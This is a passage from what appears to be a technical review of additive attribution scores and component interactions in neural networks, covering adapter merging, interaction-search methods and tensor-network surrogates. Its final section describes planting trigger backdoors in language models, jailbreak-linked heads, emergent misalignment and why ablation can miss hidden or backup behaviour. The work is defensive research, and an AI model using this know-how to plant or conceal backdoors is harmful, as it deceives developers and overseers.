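The low ratio means that, inside the template, the interaction is small compared with what fine-tuning changed, not that the interaction has gone away. The ratio also rises as more tasks are merged. With every coefficient at 1, the ratio inside the template was 0.003 for two tasks, 0.198 for four and 0.821 for six. At six, the additive prediction was almost as far from the merged network as the base network was.

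### A merge can fail even when its effects add

The companion study also tested whether interactions cause merged networks to fail. With six adapters and a coefficient of 1.5, average scores on code tasks fell from 0.91 for the specialists to 0.42. Zhu measured the interaction inside the network, at the residual stream. For two tasks A and B it is

$$I_\ell=h_\ell^{AB}-h_\ell^{A}-h_\ell^{B}+h_\ell^{0}$$

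where $h_\ell$ is the stream entering layer $\ell$ and the superscripts show which task vectors are present. Subtracting $I_\ell$ from the merged network's stream leaves exactly the additive prediction at that layer. In two-task merges, later layers rebuilt the interaction almost completely if Zhu removed it early, because the weights that had produced it were still there. Removing it near the output did make the output more additive.

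In the failing six-task network, removing the whole interaction near the output left the code score exactly the same in all three training runs. Doubling the interaction cut the score from 0.40 to 0 in one run and from 0.67 to 0.22 in another, so the intervention was strong enough to affect behaviour. Zhu also removed the interaction at every token while the network wrote its answer. Scores stayed between 0.25 and 0.39, and were lower than before in two of the three runs. A similar test on Qwen2.5-7B, with three adapters and a coefficient of 2, recovered at most 4% of the lost performance.

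These networks are real examples of the third row in the earlier table. The network that the additive model predicts is already broken, so the failure comes from the single effects and not from their interaction. Reducing the coefficient helped where removing the interaction didn't. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the average drop in code performance was 30.2% at a coefficient of 2, 14.7% at 1.5 and 10.5% at 1. However, removing only a quarter of the interaction at every token raised the six-task network's code score in all three runs, by 0.01 to 0.24, although it made the specialist's answers less likely.

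The interaction ratio is also a poor way to choose a merging method. TIES, which discards small weight changes and those whose signs conflict, had the highest ratio in the failing six-task merge (0.93) but the best code score (0.84). Plain task arithmetic had a ratio of 0.64 and a score of 0.42. When Zhu compared four methods against one shared additive prediction, their ratios were almost identical. The distance between the merged network's activations and those of the specialists ranked the methods almost perfectly by score.

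### What a passing benchmark shows

A merged network that passes a benchmark can do the benchmark's tasks with the prompt format and coefficients used in the test. Many developers mainly want to know whether it can do those tasks, and they can learn that better from a benchmark than from any interaction ratio.

A pass is much weaker evidence that the effects of the task vectors add up. The fourth row of the earlier table would pass even though the sum is off by half the digit vector's effect. A benchmark that uses the fine-tuning template tests the network where the adapters' own effects are strongest, so it may miss changes that appear on plain prompts or in another chat format. A pass with two task vectors also doesn't show that adding a third will work, because the third has its own off-task effects and introduces new interactions.

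Zhu and colleagues recommend measuring interference on unformatted prompts like those the network will receive in use, and comparing it with the interference in a second pair that shares one of the task vectors. They also recommend using benchmarks as a separate test before deployment. They did not measure whether their merged networks complied with harmful requests, so the larger interaction between code and safety doesn't show that the merged network was less safe.

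A failed benchmark doesn't show why the merge failed either. For a two-task merge, a developer can run the base network, both specialists and the merged network on the same prompts, then score the answers that the summed logits would have given. If those answers are wrong too, removing the interaction won't help, and the developer needs to shorten the vectors or reduce their off-task effects. If the summed logits give the right answers and the merged network doesn't, the interaction caused the failure.

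## Does adding interaction terms fix the surrogate, and at what cost?

A surrogate is a simple model that predicts how the network responds to changes. One way to repair an additive surrogate is to score combinations of parts as well as single parts. It would be exact if it included every combination, but there are too many to measure.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which give 144 single effects, 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Butler and colleagues took about 1.7 seconds to ablate a set of heads and rerun the model on 120 questions. At that rate, one GPU would take ten days to test every pair of the model's 1,024 heads and nearly ten years to test every triple. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images form 1.25 billion pairs, and testing each pair would require training a network.

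### Check the output measure first

Changing the output measure takes far less work than modelling interactions, and sometimes makes interaction terms unnecessary. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) ablated heads that push image-reading models to answer from prior knowledge instead of the image. In Qwen-VL 7B, no single ablation changed the answer in 85.5% of the examples where ablating the whole group did. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%.

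Exactly additive effects, rather than strong interaction, could explain this pattern, since single ablations still lowered the prior answer's margin by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. For example, if 21 heads each contribute 0.5 logits to a margin of 5, ablating any one of them leaves the answer unchanged, but ablating all of them lowers the margin to −5.5 and changes the answer.

Some measures can show an interaction even when the underlying effects add exactly. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied heads linked to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, and compared their joint effect with the sum of their separate effects. It measured these effects in KL divergence, which is a measure of how far the output probabilities move. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in logits. Two equal logit changes that add exactly therefore give about four times the divergence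 of one change, which is twice the sum of their separate divergences.

### Assumptions that shorten the search

If interactions remain in a suitable measure, a researcher can avoid testing every combination only by assuming something about them:

| Assumption | Meaning | Example where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Only a few interactions are large | Thousands of weak interactions add up |
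| Low order | Large interactions involve few parts | The output needs ten parts at once |
| Hierarchy | If a large set interacts strongly, its smaller subsets have large terms too | The output depends only on whether the number of parts present is odd |
| Low rank | A few products of simple factors reproduce all the outcomes | The outcomes follow no compact pattern |

Another option is to study interactions among only a few heads chosen in advance. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) mapped all 45 pairs among ten heads from the Mary-and-John circuit. Name movers 9.9 and 10.0 and previous-token head 4.11 had little effect when patched alone but contributed in pairs. The strongest redundancy was between duplicate-token and induction heads, which both signal that a name has occurred twice. The search was small because earlier work had already narrowed 144 heads to a circuit.

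### How SPEX finds large interactions

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, assume sparsity and low order. Their method uses the Fourier expansion introduced earlier, with a keep-probability of one half, so each $z_i$ is +1 or −1. It looks for the few large coefficients $c_U$ without knowing which sets $U$ they belong to:

1. Connect each part to a random selection of eight on/off switches. A part is present when an odd number of its switches are on. Run the network at all 256 settings of the switches.
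2. Apply a Fourier transform to turn the 256 outputs into 256 totals. Each coefficient contributes to exactly one total. If few coefficients are large, many totals contain only one of them.
3. Repeat the batch with a fixed group of parts flipped between present and absent. A coefficient changes sign if the flipped group contains an odd number of the parts in $U$. Flipping one part at a time would take a batch per part, but an error-correcting code supplies about $5\log_2 n$ groups whose pattern of sign changes identifies up to five parts.
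4. Do this with three independent sets of connections. Subtract each coefficient found from the other totals that contain it, which may leave another large coefficient on its own, and continue until no new ones appear.

This takes about $3 \times 256 \times 5\log_2 n$ runs. For 144 heads, that is roughly 27,500 runs, even though there are 481 million five-way interactions. If too many coefficients are large, the totals mix them together and the method can fail.

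ProxySPEX, the method Butler and colleagues used on Llama's heads, adds the hierarchy assumption. It draws random sets, runs the network on each, and fits gradient-boosted decision trees to the results, with each small tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It then computes the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough in two of the tests.

Trees suit hierarchical interactions because they choose one split at a time. If part A matters on its own, a tree can split on A first and then capture an effect of B that appears only when A is present. In two tasks, dropping one member from one of the largest interactions left a subset that was also among the largest more than 80% of the time on average. These interactions were between words or image patches, not heads. The trees did poorly in a simulation with five-way interactions and no lower-order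 terms.

### Comparison with linear fits

Interactions between input features clearly improve prediction. Butler and colleagues masked words, sentences or image patches and predicted the output for 1,000 new random masks per input. On average across datasets, ProxySPEX, which models interactions, was about 15–25% more faithful (measured by explained variance) than LASSO, the penalised linear regression that datamodels also use. LASSO stopped improving as the number of masks grew, but ProxySPEX did not. SPEX needed about ten times as many runs as ProxySPEX for the same accuracy, and with few runs it did worse than LASSO.

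Single-feature scores can miss interactions between words, as an example from SPEX shows. GPT-4o mini usually failed a trolley problem changed to make the answer obvious. According to single-feature scores, the word "trolley" was responsible, but replacing it barely helped. SPEX found a four-way interaction among "pulling", "lever" and the two uses of "trolley". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero.

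The 5,000 attention-head ablations behind the pruning comparison described earlier took about 2.5 hours on one GPU. But each search covered only three neighbouring layers, so it couldn't find interactions between early and late layers. The test set had 111 questions, so one answer changed accuracy by almost a percentage point.

Scaling up the remaining heads in each layer may also have created some of the interactions, because it made each head's contribution depend on how many others in its layer were present. Rescaling alone can't explain why interactions within layers grew with depth, since Butler and colleagues rescaled early and late layers in the same way.

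ProxySPEX looked for interactions among training images using 300,000 existing CIFAR-10 networks, each trained on half the images. It found redundant groups of similar images, and images from different classes that together helped define a boundary. Butler and colleagues present these as examples, which don't show how much the interactions improve predictions for new networks.

In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, a successor to ProxySPEX, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) reduce the error from relying on trees. They also fit trees, but then use the trees' prediction errors to estimate the interactions the trees missed. Across 54 datasets, this method estimated interactions more accurately than ProxySPEX. But the correction is noisy for higher-order interactions. The bound on its variance grows as $n^{k-1}$ divided by the number of ablation runs, where $n$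 is the total number of parts and $k$ is the number that interact. For triples among 144 heads, $n^2$ is 20,736, so the correction would need far more than 20,736 ablation runs. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 parts.

SPEX and ProxySPEX both fit their models to sets with about half the parts missing, whereas Shah and colleagues removed at most 15% in their main tests. The accuracy of SPEX and ProxySPEX may therefore not carry over to a nearly intact network.

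### What pairwise terms miss

Pair terms can't capture every kind of redundancy. In the earlier example of three interchangeable parts, where any one is enough for an output of 1, every single effect and pairwise interaction in the intact network is zero. The table shows the drop that different surrogates predict for removing all three:

| How the researcher obtains the terms | Single terms only | Single and pair terms | True drop |
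|---|---|---|---|
| Ablations from the intact network | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Regression with 10% of parts removed | 0.03 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Regression with 50% of parts removed | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

With 10% removed, pair terms raise the explained variance from 3% to 27%. With 50% removed, they raise it from 43% to 86%. But they don't change the predicted drop from removing all three parts, because they add the same amount when every part is present as when every part is absent. The same fit also wrongly predicts that removing one part raises the output by 0.25.

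A three-way term fixes this case, but four interchangeable parts need a four-way term, and so on. The pairwise term that Heo and colleagues added to influence functions has the same limit.

### Low rank instead of low order

Redundancy among many parts needs many interaction terms but has a short formula. With $x_j$ equal to 1 if part $j$ is present and 0 if not, the output when any one of $k$ parts suffices is

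$$1 - \prod_{j=1}^{k}(1-x_j)$$

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* builds surrogates from such products. Its simpler version, called CP, is

$$g(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{R}\prod_{j=1}^{d}(\alpha_{rj}+\beta_{rj}x_j)$$

where $d$ is the number of parts and the rank $R$ is the number of products. The redundant function needs two products however large $k$ is, and a function that needs all $k$ parts takes one. With 24 parts and a rank of 4, the model has 192 parameters, whereas a polynomial with every term up to triples has 2,324 terms besides the constant. The other version, a tensor train, multiplies small matrices in a fixed order. It works best when interchangeable parts are next to each other in that order.

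The main test used 24 groups of training examples. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on random subsets of these groups, to solve chains of additions modulo 31. Each chain needed two rules from the removable groups, and any of three groups could supply each rule. The outcome was the log-probability of the correct final answer. The table shows errors after fitting on 1,024 subsets:

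| Surrogate | Variance left unexplained on random subsets | Error for removing a rule's three groups (nats) | Error for removing one group (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 67% | 2.74 | 1.18 |
| All terms up to pairs | 35% | 2.13 | 0.96 |
| All terms up to triples (cubic ridge) | 34% | 3.87 | 1.33 |
| Selected terms up to triples | 27% | 6.29 | 3.14 |
| CP | 9% | 1.94 | 0.78 |
| Tensor train | 7% | 1.40 | 0.56 |

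All these surrogates also included a curve for the number of groups present, so the linear one was slightly more flexible than an additive model.

Adding three-way interaction terms improved predictions for random subsets, but it made predictions for joint removals worse than those of the linear surrogate. The random subsets contained about 12 of the 24 groups on average, whereas the joint-removal test left 21. A random subset has 21 or more groups only about once in 7,200 draws, so the fitting data probably couldn't correct the errors that appeared in this test. Low error on random subsets is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate can predict the effect of removing a few groups from the full set.

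The tensor train's advantage also depended on how much data it had. With 256 subsets, its joint-removal error was 2.61, slightly worse than the linear surrogate's 2.56. A kernel method, which predicts from the outcomes of similar subsets, had an error of 2.08. Even with 1,024 subsets, the tensor train was no better than a baseline that only counted groups at predicting the effect of removing one group.

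### Finding triples and choosing data

A second task had 12 groups and chains that needed three rules, and two groups could supply each rule. Of the 220 possible triples of groups, eight supply all three rules. The researchers ranked the triples by predicted three-way interaction and measured average precision, which is 1 if those eight come first. With 160 new subsets, the tensor train scored 0.779 and 0.746 in two sets of training runs, while cubic ridge scored 0.356 and 0.281. The surrogate with only pair terms averaged 0.052, close to the score for a random ordering.

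Cubic ridge did better than the tensor train at small budgets, averaging 0.143 against 0.120 with 48 subsets and 0.200 against 0.173 with 64. The tensor train did better from 96 subsets onwards.

Surrogates that recovered interactions better didn't always choose better training data. In the 24-group task with 1,024 subsets, cubic ridge chose a set that supplied every required rule for all ten chains, while the tensor train and the linear surrogate each did so for eight.

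These tasks favour low-rank surrogates by design. In a less artificial test, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on different combinations of ten groups of facts about sport and music. The linear surrogate explained 58% of the variance in held-out outcomes, one with added pairwise terms explained 57%, and CP explained 67%. When they fine-tuned a text classifier on news articles, simpler surrogates estimated the groups' contributions better overall.

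The amount of interaction can also change during training. In a modular-arithmetic experiment, researchers trained networks on all 256 subsets of eight groups of training data and tested them repeatedly. On one target task, the variance that the best additive model failed to explain peaked at about 66% and fell to 22% by the end. Two halves of one kind of training data complemented each other near the point where the network learned the task, but were redundant by the end.

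### Why one score per group isn't enough

Even a perfect interaction model loses information if a researcher reduces it to one score per group. The paper proves this with four training groups. The outcome is 1 (success) if training includes at least one of groups 1 and 2, and at least one of groups 3 and 4, and 0 otherwise.

A group's Shapley value is its average effect when the groups are added in random order. By symmetry, each group's value is 1/4, so the values in every pair sum to 1/2. But four of the six pairs succeed, while {1,2} and {3,4} fail. A different function, in which each group adds 1/4 to the outcome, has the same Shapley values.

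Other scores can't solve the problem. To rank every successful pair above both failures, they would have to satisfy

$$w_1+w_3 > w_1+w_2 \quad\text{and}\quad w_2+w_4 > w_3+w_4$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $w_1+w_2+w_3+w_4$ on both sides, which is a contradiction. A researcher who has fitted an interaction model should therefore use it to predict the joint effect directly. Summing single scores instead caused the fall in rank correlation described earlier.

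### Testing an additive model on held-out joint interventions

Testing an additive model takes far fewer runs than finding all the interactions it leaves out. The researcher holds the scores fixed, predicts the effects of new joint interventions, and then runs those interventions. They should match the claim in size, ablation method, inputs and output measure. For example, halving the activations of random pairs of heads provides little evidence about whether zero-ablating ten heads lowers a logit difference by 3.

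Random sets of the right size show how accurate the surrogate is on average, but they can miss important combinations of heads. In GPT-2 small, only about one in 4,060 sets of ten heads contains all three name movers, so 300 random sets have a 7% chance of including such a set. The researcher should also test the exact set in the claim and sets chosen to make the sum fail, such as the highest-scoring heads, heads with similar functions, and heads from one layer. Conditional co-ablation can suggest backup heads to include.

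The results should include the average absolute error, the direction of the errors and the worst cases, separately for random and chosen sets. An error of 0.2 logits hardly matters if the claimed effect is 3, but it could reverse the sign of a claimed effect of 0.1. Ratios are less reliable. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) compared the joint effect of ablating attention heads and selected MLP units in medical language models with the sum of their separate effects. It warns that the ratio of the interaction to the sum is unstable and relies on the unnormalised difference instead. In AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was 1.81 smaller than the sum. The paper doesn't interpret the other models' differences, all 0.36 or less, because the measurements weren't repeated.

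The number of test runs doesn't depend on the number of components. At Butler and colleagues' speed, 300 joint ablations would take under nine minutes, plus the time for the single ablations or regression that produced the scores. For training data, 300 tests require at least 300 training runs, and more if results vary a lot between runs. If a researcher adds interaction terms because of a failed test, the test results have become fitting data, and the new surrogate needs fresh test sets. Noise stability can help show whether a poor fit comes from interactions or from bad scores, but only on average over random sets.

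Passing the test doesn't rule out rare failures. If all 300 random sets stay within the permitted error, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such sets exceed it. GPT-2 small has about 770 trillion sets of ten heads, so more than seven trillion could still fail. Testing sets that seem likely to fail helps only if the researcher picks the right ones. The parts may also interact even if the surrogate passes, because positive and negative interactions can cancel in the tested sets. If the inputs, ablation method or weights change, the researcher needs to run the test again.

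## What can additive scores support in claims about safety-relevant behaviour?

Safety claims about a model usually involve more than predicting an output measure. A developer may want to claim that certain components carry a backdoor (a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger), or that merging in a new skill hasn't weakened the model's refusals. Additive scores support some of these claims much better than others.

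| Claim | Additive evidence | Main threat | Joint test |
|---|---|---|---|
| These components contribute to the behaviour | Scores that are larger on inputs with the behaviour than on matched inputs without it | Scores that depend on the ablation method and on which other parts are present | Ablate the set, and compare with random sets of the same size |
| Ablating them removes it | A predicted joint effect large enough to stop the behaviour | Self-repair, and inputs that the scores don't cover | Ablate the whole set and count failures on new inputs |
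| Nothing else implements it | Scores near zero for every other component | Backup components | Ablate the set, then search again |
| These training examples caused it | High influence scores | Near-copies, and a poor measure of the behaviour | Retrain several times without the examples |
| This merge leaves safety behaviour intact | Small single effects on safety prompts | Interactions, and small harms that add up | Run the merged network on safety prompts in every format it will meet |

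### These components contribute to the behaviour

The clearest success of additive scores in this area came when Shah and colleagues used COAR to find a backdoor in a small image classifier. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after adding a blue square to half of the aeroplane images. The square became a trigger, and adding it to test images lowered accuracy from 89% to 37%.

They then computed COAR scores for ten images, each with and without the square. For each filter $i$, they compared its scores on the triggered images $T$ with its scores on the clean images $R$:

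$$\tau_i=\frac{\mu_i(T)-\mu_i(R)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2(T)/|T|+\sigma_i^2(R)/|R|}}$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of the filter's scores over the images. A strongly negative $\tau_i$ means that the filter hurts the right answer more, or helps it less, when the square is present. Shah and colleagues ablated the 25 filters with the most negative values, about 1% of the network's 2,306. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 37% to 84%, while accuracy on clean images changed by no more than 1%. The correlation between the outputs for an image with and without the square rose from 0.41 to 0.92.

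The edit recovered about 90% of the accuracy lost to the trigger, which is strong evidence that these filters carry much of the backdoor. That evidence comes from the ablation. The scores only had to pick out a useful set of filters, which they could have done even if their sum was far from the true joint effect. The conditions were favourable, because the researchers knew the trigger, could make exact pairs of images, and worked with a small network. Another edit by the same method had a larger side effect. In a classifier of celebrity photographs, ablating 26 filters raised accuracy on the group it had classified least accurately from 47% to 85%, but lowered overall accuracy by 5%.

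In larger language models, single ablations can identify contributors whose effects clearly don't add. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) ablated individual attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by making each one spread its attention evenly. In the layers most important to the backdoor, ablating one head cut the backdoor's success rate by 38–60%, averaging 54%. If these effects added, ablating two average heads would cut it by more than 100%, which is impossible. As with accuracy, effects that don't add in the success rate may still add in a margin.

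The size of the intervention matters too. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) studied heads linked to compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Fully ablating selected heads reduced compliance and mostly preserved harmless behaviour. Scaling the heads' outputs up or down had weak and inconsistent effects, even for heads that mattered when ablated, so a score from a partial change would have poorly predicted the effect of removing them fully.

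Few experiments in larger models compare the joint effect of safety-relevant components with the sum of their individual effects. Most of the relevant experiments measure only single ablations, or one joint ablation without the sum of the individual effects. There is even less evidence on deception, because the nearest cases are planted backdoors that make a model repeat a fixed phrase, which requires no deceptive planning.

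### Ablating them removes it

A behaviour can survive the removal of components that contribute strongly to it. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) ablates heads that suppress refusals in reasoning models as a possible safety fix, and names self-repair as one limit on the method. Removing more heads isn't always an option, because the model's generated text may collapse.

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, tested removal much more strictly. They planted a backdoor in three language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on 10,500 examples, 500 of which paired a trigger tag with a hateful phrase repeated ten times. They used a sparse version of LoRA in which only an adapter's few most active internal units contribute at each token.

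Masiak and colleagues scored these units on pairs of prompts with and without the trigger, ranked them, and tested longer and longer lists from the top of the ranking. A set had to pass two joint tests on separate prompts:

- With the set ablated, the backdoor must never fire.
- With the rest of the adapter ablated, the set alone must produce the backdoor about as reliably as the full adapter does.

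They also ran the procedure on ordinary LoRA adapters. These are the median results for Gemma-2-2B with adapters in nine layers:

| Measure | Ordinary adapter | Sparse adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of units in the set that passed | 69.4% | 7.4% |
| Backdoor success after ablating a random set of the same size | 0% | 100% |
| Instruction-following kept after ablating the set that passed (1 = all) | 0.28 | 0.98 |

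In the ordinary adapter, ablating the chosen set removed the backdoor, but so did ablating a random set of the same size. The removal is therefore little evidence about the chosen units in particular. Ablation would have looked equally successful in the two adapters if the test had checked only whether the backdoor stopped.

The training set-up also made the claim easier to test, because all the fine-tuning went into the adapter and the search didn't have to cover the base model. Localising backdoors among a model's ordinary components has been less reliable. Masiak and colleagues cite a study by Yu and co-authors in which ablating about 3% of attention heads cut a backdoor's success by over 90% in the best case, but the result didn't hold across types of backdoor.

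Removal can also damage something the scores never measured. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) found that a backdoor in a language model can correspond to a single direction in its activations, and that this direction overlaps with the directions that control refusal. Ablating the backdoor direction therefore made the model less safe in other ways. The paper's method removes the backdoor direction but preserves its overlap with refusal. Scores computed only from the backdoor's success would not have reflected this side effect, even if they added up accurately.

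### Nothing else implements it

Additive scores are weakest here, because the claim depends on scores near zero being right. Gong and colleagues proved that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical scores in the intact network. Ahmad and colleagues point out that earlier studies of self-repair measured what each component writes directly to the output, a measure that becomes less reliable further from the output. They argue that this is why those studies found compensating components only in late layers. Compensation in earlier layers may be harder to detect.

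Searching again after ablating the known components can reveal some of the components that the first search missed. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied ten vision-language models, and their first search found only 38–78% of the refusal-related neurons they eventually confirmed.

Redundancy can also be deliberate. *NeuronGuard* (2026) describes a defence that trains a model to keep refusing harmful requests while its main safety neurons are ablated. If the training works, single ablations will make those neurons look less important, although refusal has become more robust.

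A set that passes both of Masiak and colleagues' tests needn't be the only implementation of the backdoor. To check their method against a known answer, they trained 11 further models in which only a designated group of adapter units could learn the backdoor. Ablating the whole group stopped the backdoor on all 4,000 test prompts. Keeping only that group met their standard for reproducing the backdoor in two of the 11 models, but keeping smaller sets drawn from it met the standard in all 11. The backdoor worked nearly 100% of the time with the first 10 to 30 units and less often as they added more, so some units must suppress it once the rest of the adapter is gone.

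One successful ablation can't show that a set of components is complete. If removing the set stops a behaviour, the remaining components don't produce it together, but a smaller group of them might still do so if the components that suppress that group were removed too. A researcher can rule out particular groups by testing them.

Further training can bring a behaviour back as well. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied networks that had learned logical clauses and then been made to forget some of them. Traces of the erased clauses remained, and fine-tuning on unrelated clauses could restore the erased ones. The paper suggests that the erasure may have moved the weights so little that almost any change could undo it, or that the erased clause may share features with others that the network is still learning. A claim that a model has permanently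 lost some knowledge therefore needs both an ablation test and a test after further fine-tuning.

Several planted behaviours in one model can also affect one another. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether training a known, harmless backdoor into a model would displace unknown ones. This erased about 56% of the original backdoors, but only about 36% when up to four were present together. Removing one known backdoor also removed 52 of 60 others in the same models, leaving eight in place. How hard a backdoor is to remove therefore depends on what else the model has learned.

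### These training examples caused it

Developers can use high influence scores to find the training data behind a harmful behaviour, if the scores measure the right behaviour. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* with a conditional backdoor in a Qwen3-8B model fine-tuned on science questions. In some contexts, a trigger made the model give a particular wrong answer. The training data also paired triggers with correct answers in other contexts, so searching for a trigger alone would also pick out harmless examples.

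The backdoor worked on 80.9% of the prompts meant to activate it. The most successful method was TracIn, which adds up, over several points in training, how closely the gradient of a training example matches the gradient of the behaviour. Its results depended heavily on how the researchers measured that behaviour:

| Measure of behaviour used by TracIn | Poisoned share of the top 5% | Poisoned share of the top 10% |
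|---|---|---|
| Logit of the chosen answer | 94.7% | 84.3% |
| Loss on the whole response | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| Loss on the explanation only | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Random selection, for comparison | 10.8% | 10.5% |

The explanation's loss was hardly better than chance because the backdoor changed the answer but not the explanation, so approximating this quantity more accurately would not have helped. Measures based on the explanation did better when the task was to find training examples with corrupted explanations.

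Removing the 10% of examples that TracIn ranked highest by answer logit reduced the backdoor's success to about 5%, with little change in accuracy on clean questions. This is direct evidence that the removed examples caused most of the behaviour. The result doesn't show that their effects are additive, because Li and colleagues used the scores to rank examples, not to predict the size of the drop.

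A failed removal would be harder to interpret. If two groups of examples can each teach the backdoor, retraining without only one of them leaves it in place, so neither group appears responsible. The developer has to retrain without each group separately and without both, repeat each run to allow for random variation, and compare the results with those from removing random examples.

### This merge leaves safety behaviour intact

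Merging adapters that each have a small effect isn't guaranteed to be safe, even if the effects add perfectly. Three adapters can each lower a model's margin in favour of refusing without changing its answer, yet together push the margin below zero. Summing the three reductions predicts this failure, which refusal tests of the individual adapters would miss.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) is rare in reporting both the summed effects and the merged result. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Nadaf asked whether spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four domains makes the misalignment worse than the separate lessons would.

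Nadaf trained adapters for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on four domains: insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. One adapter used a mixture of all four, with about 230,000 tokens in total, and four others each used a single domain with a quarter of that amount. The main measure was the rise in the log-probability of prewritten misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The single-domain adapters each raised that log-probability by 109 to 123 nats.

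| Change to the model | Rise in log-probability of misaligned answers (nats) |
|---|---|
| Sum of the four single effects | 472.2 |
| Four adapters added together, with no further training | 115.6 |
| One adapter trained on all four bad domains | 128.2 |
| One adapter trained on four harmless domains | 115.2 |

Adding the four adapters' separate effects predicts a rise four times as large as the merged adapters produced. The merge had less effect than three of the four adapters did alone. The measure saturates, since training on a full domain's budget instead of a quarter of it changed the result by only a few nats. The measure therefore could not have reached the sum, and comparing the sum with the jointly trained adapter would have been misleading.

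Nadaf used the merged adapter as the control instead. If training on several domains only added up their separate weight changes, the merged and jointly trained adapters would be identical, and the saturation would affect both equally. Joint training raised the measure by 12.6 nats more than merging did, with a 95% interval of 9.3 to 16.0. Comparing joint training with the harmless mixture gave a similar difference of 13.0 nats, so variety in the data doesn't explain the result.

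The interpretation is less certain than the measurement, because separate training runs seldom add up to a joint run, even on harmless data. Merging separately trained harmless adapters would show how much of the 12.6 nats comes from this general failure to add up. The effect was also well below the 47.3 nats that Nadaf had set in advance as a meaningful size. Its sign reverses if the rise in the log-probability of *aligned* answers is subtracted, with joint training then scoring 9.2 nats lower than merging.

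The harmless mixture is the most useful warning for anyone checking whether a merge is safe. It raised the log-probability of misaligned answers almost as much as the bad mixture did, but a judge model rated 1.0% of its answers as misaligned, compared with 26.9% for the bad mixture. Log-probability can therefore shift a lot when there is almost no bad behaviour. The final test has to use the merged network's own answers, at the coefficients the developer plans to use and in several prompt formats, because interference between adapters can change with the format.

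### Choosing a set by its predicted effect

All five claims usually concern sets that someone has chosen because of their scores. This choice favours the surrogate's errors. A component can reach the top of a ranking because its effect is large or because its score is too high, and the highest scores tend to combine both. If the true scores and the errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected true score is

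$$\mathbb E[w_i\mid \hat w_i]=\hat w_i\,\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_w^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

where $\hat w_i$ is the estimated score, $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the true scores and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the errors. Take 2,306 filters with both variances equal to 1. The 25 highest estimates average about 3.7, but the true scores of those filters average only about 1.9. The sum is twice the real joint effect even if there are no interactions at all.

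The same bias makes the surrogate underestimate side effects, which is more dangerous than overestimating them. A developer who looks for a set with a large effect on a backdoor and almost none on ordinary behaviour will favour sets whose predicted side effects are too small. The developer then needs to measure the actual side effects on inputs that were not used to choose the set.

The experiments support this argument about predicted sizes, but they don't show that high-scoring sets are generally bad choices. Heo and colleagues' selection of fine-tuning data went wrong, but Shah and colleagues removed 25 filters and Li and colleagues removed examples, and both removals worked well. Redundancy does less harm in removal than in choosing training data. Removal also works when the set is larger than necessary, as long as the side effects stay small.

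### Good averages and rare inputs

Safety claims often concern inputs that hardly affect an average. Suppose a trigger appears in one prompt in 10,000, and an additive model is off by 10 logits on those prompts and by 0.1 on all others. Its mean absolute error is 0.101 logits, and it would be 0.1 if the model were off by 0.1 on every prompt. A test on 300 random prompts has a 3% chance of including one with the trigger. The damage from removing experts in mixture-of-experts models was similarly concentrated in a small share of token positions.

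Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting separate scores for each image, including images with the trigger. Masiak and colleagues also knew their trigger and built their tests around it. Even so, for some sets, removal stopped the backdoor on every verification prompt but failed on a few new ones, though removal worked on at least 99.9% of held-out prompts in every model. Where the backdoor never fired in 4,000 prompts, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.075%, or 750 per million, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to prompts like those in the test.

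Nadaf's attempts to remove emergent misalignment after training illustrate how an average can miss a tendency that remains in the model. One edit changed certain weights to remove a few directions that separate reckless speakers from cautious ones. When Nadaf added those directions to the edited model's activations, misaligned answers became more likely at the same steering strength as in the unedited model. A particular kind of trigger prompt also brought the tendency back, though Nadaf tested this at only one strength. The edit had suppressed the tendency without removing it, which a low rate of bad answers on standard questions wouldn't have revealed.

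### When a direct test is enough

Despite these objections, scores can be useful without being accurate. There are about $7\times10^{58}$ ways to choose 25 filters from 2,306, too many to test. Researchers can use scores to choose one set, then check whether it works with a single ablation. Even crude scores can help. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, the simplest method of choosing heads, based on the change in the size of their outputs, led to the largest reduction in jailbreak compliance on new prompts.

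Direct confirmation is enough when the claim is about the same intervention, model and kind of input as the test, and the researcher has checked side effects and random sets. An example is "Ablating these 25 filters restores most of the accuracy lost to this blue square." The measured result would support this claim even if the scores used to choose the filters had been guesses.

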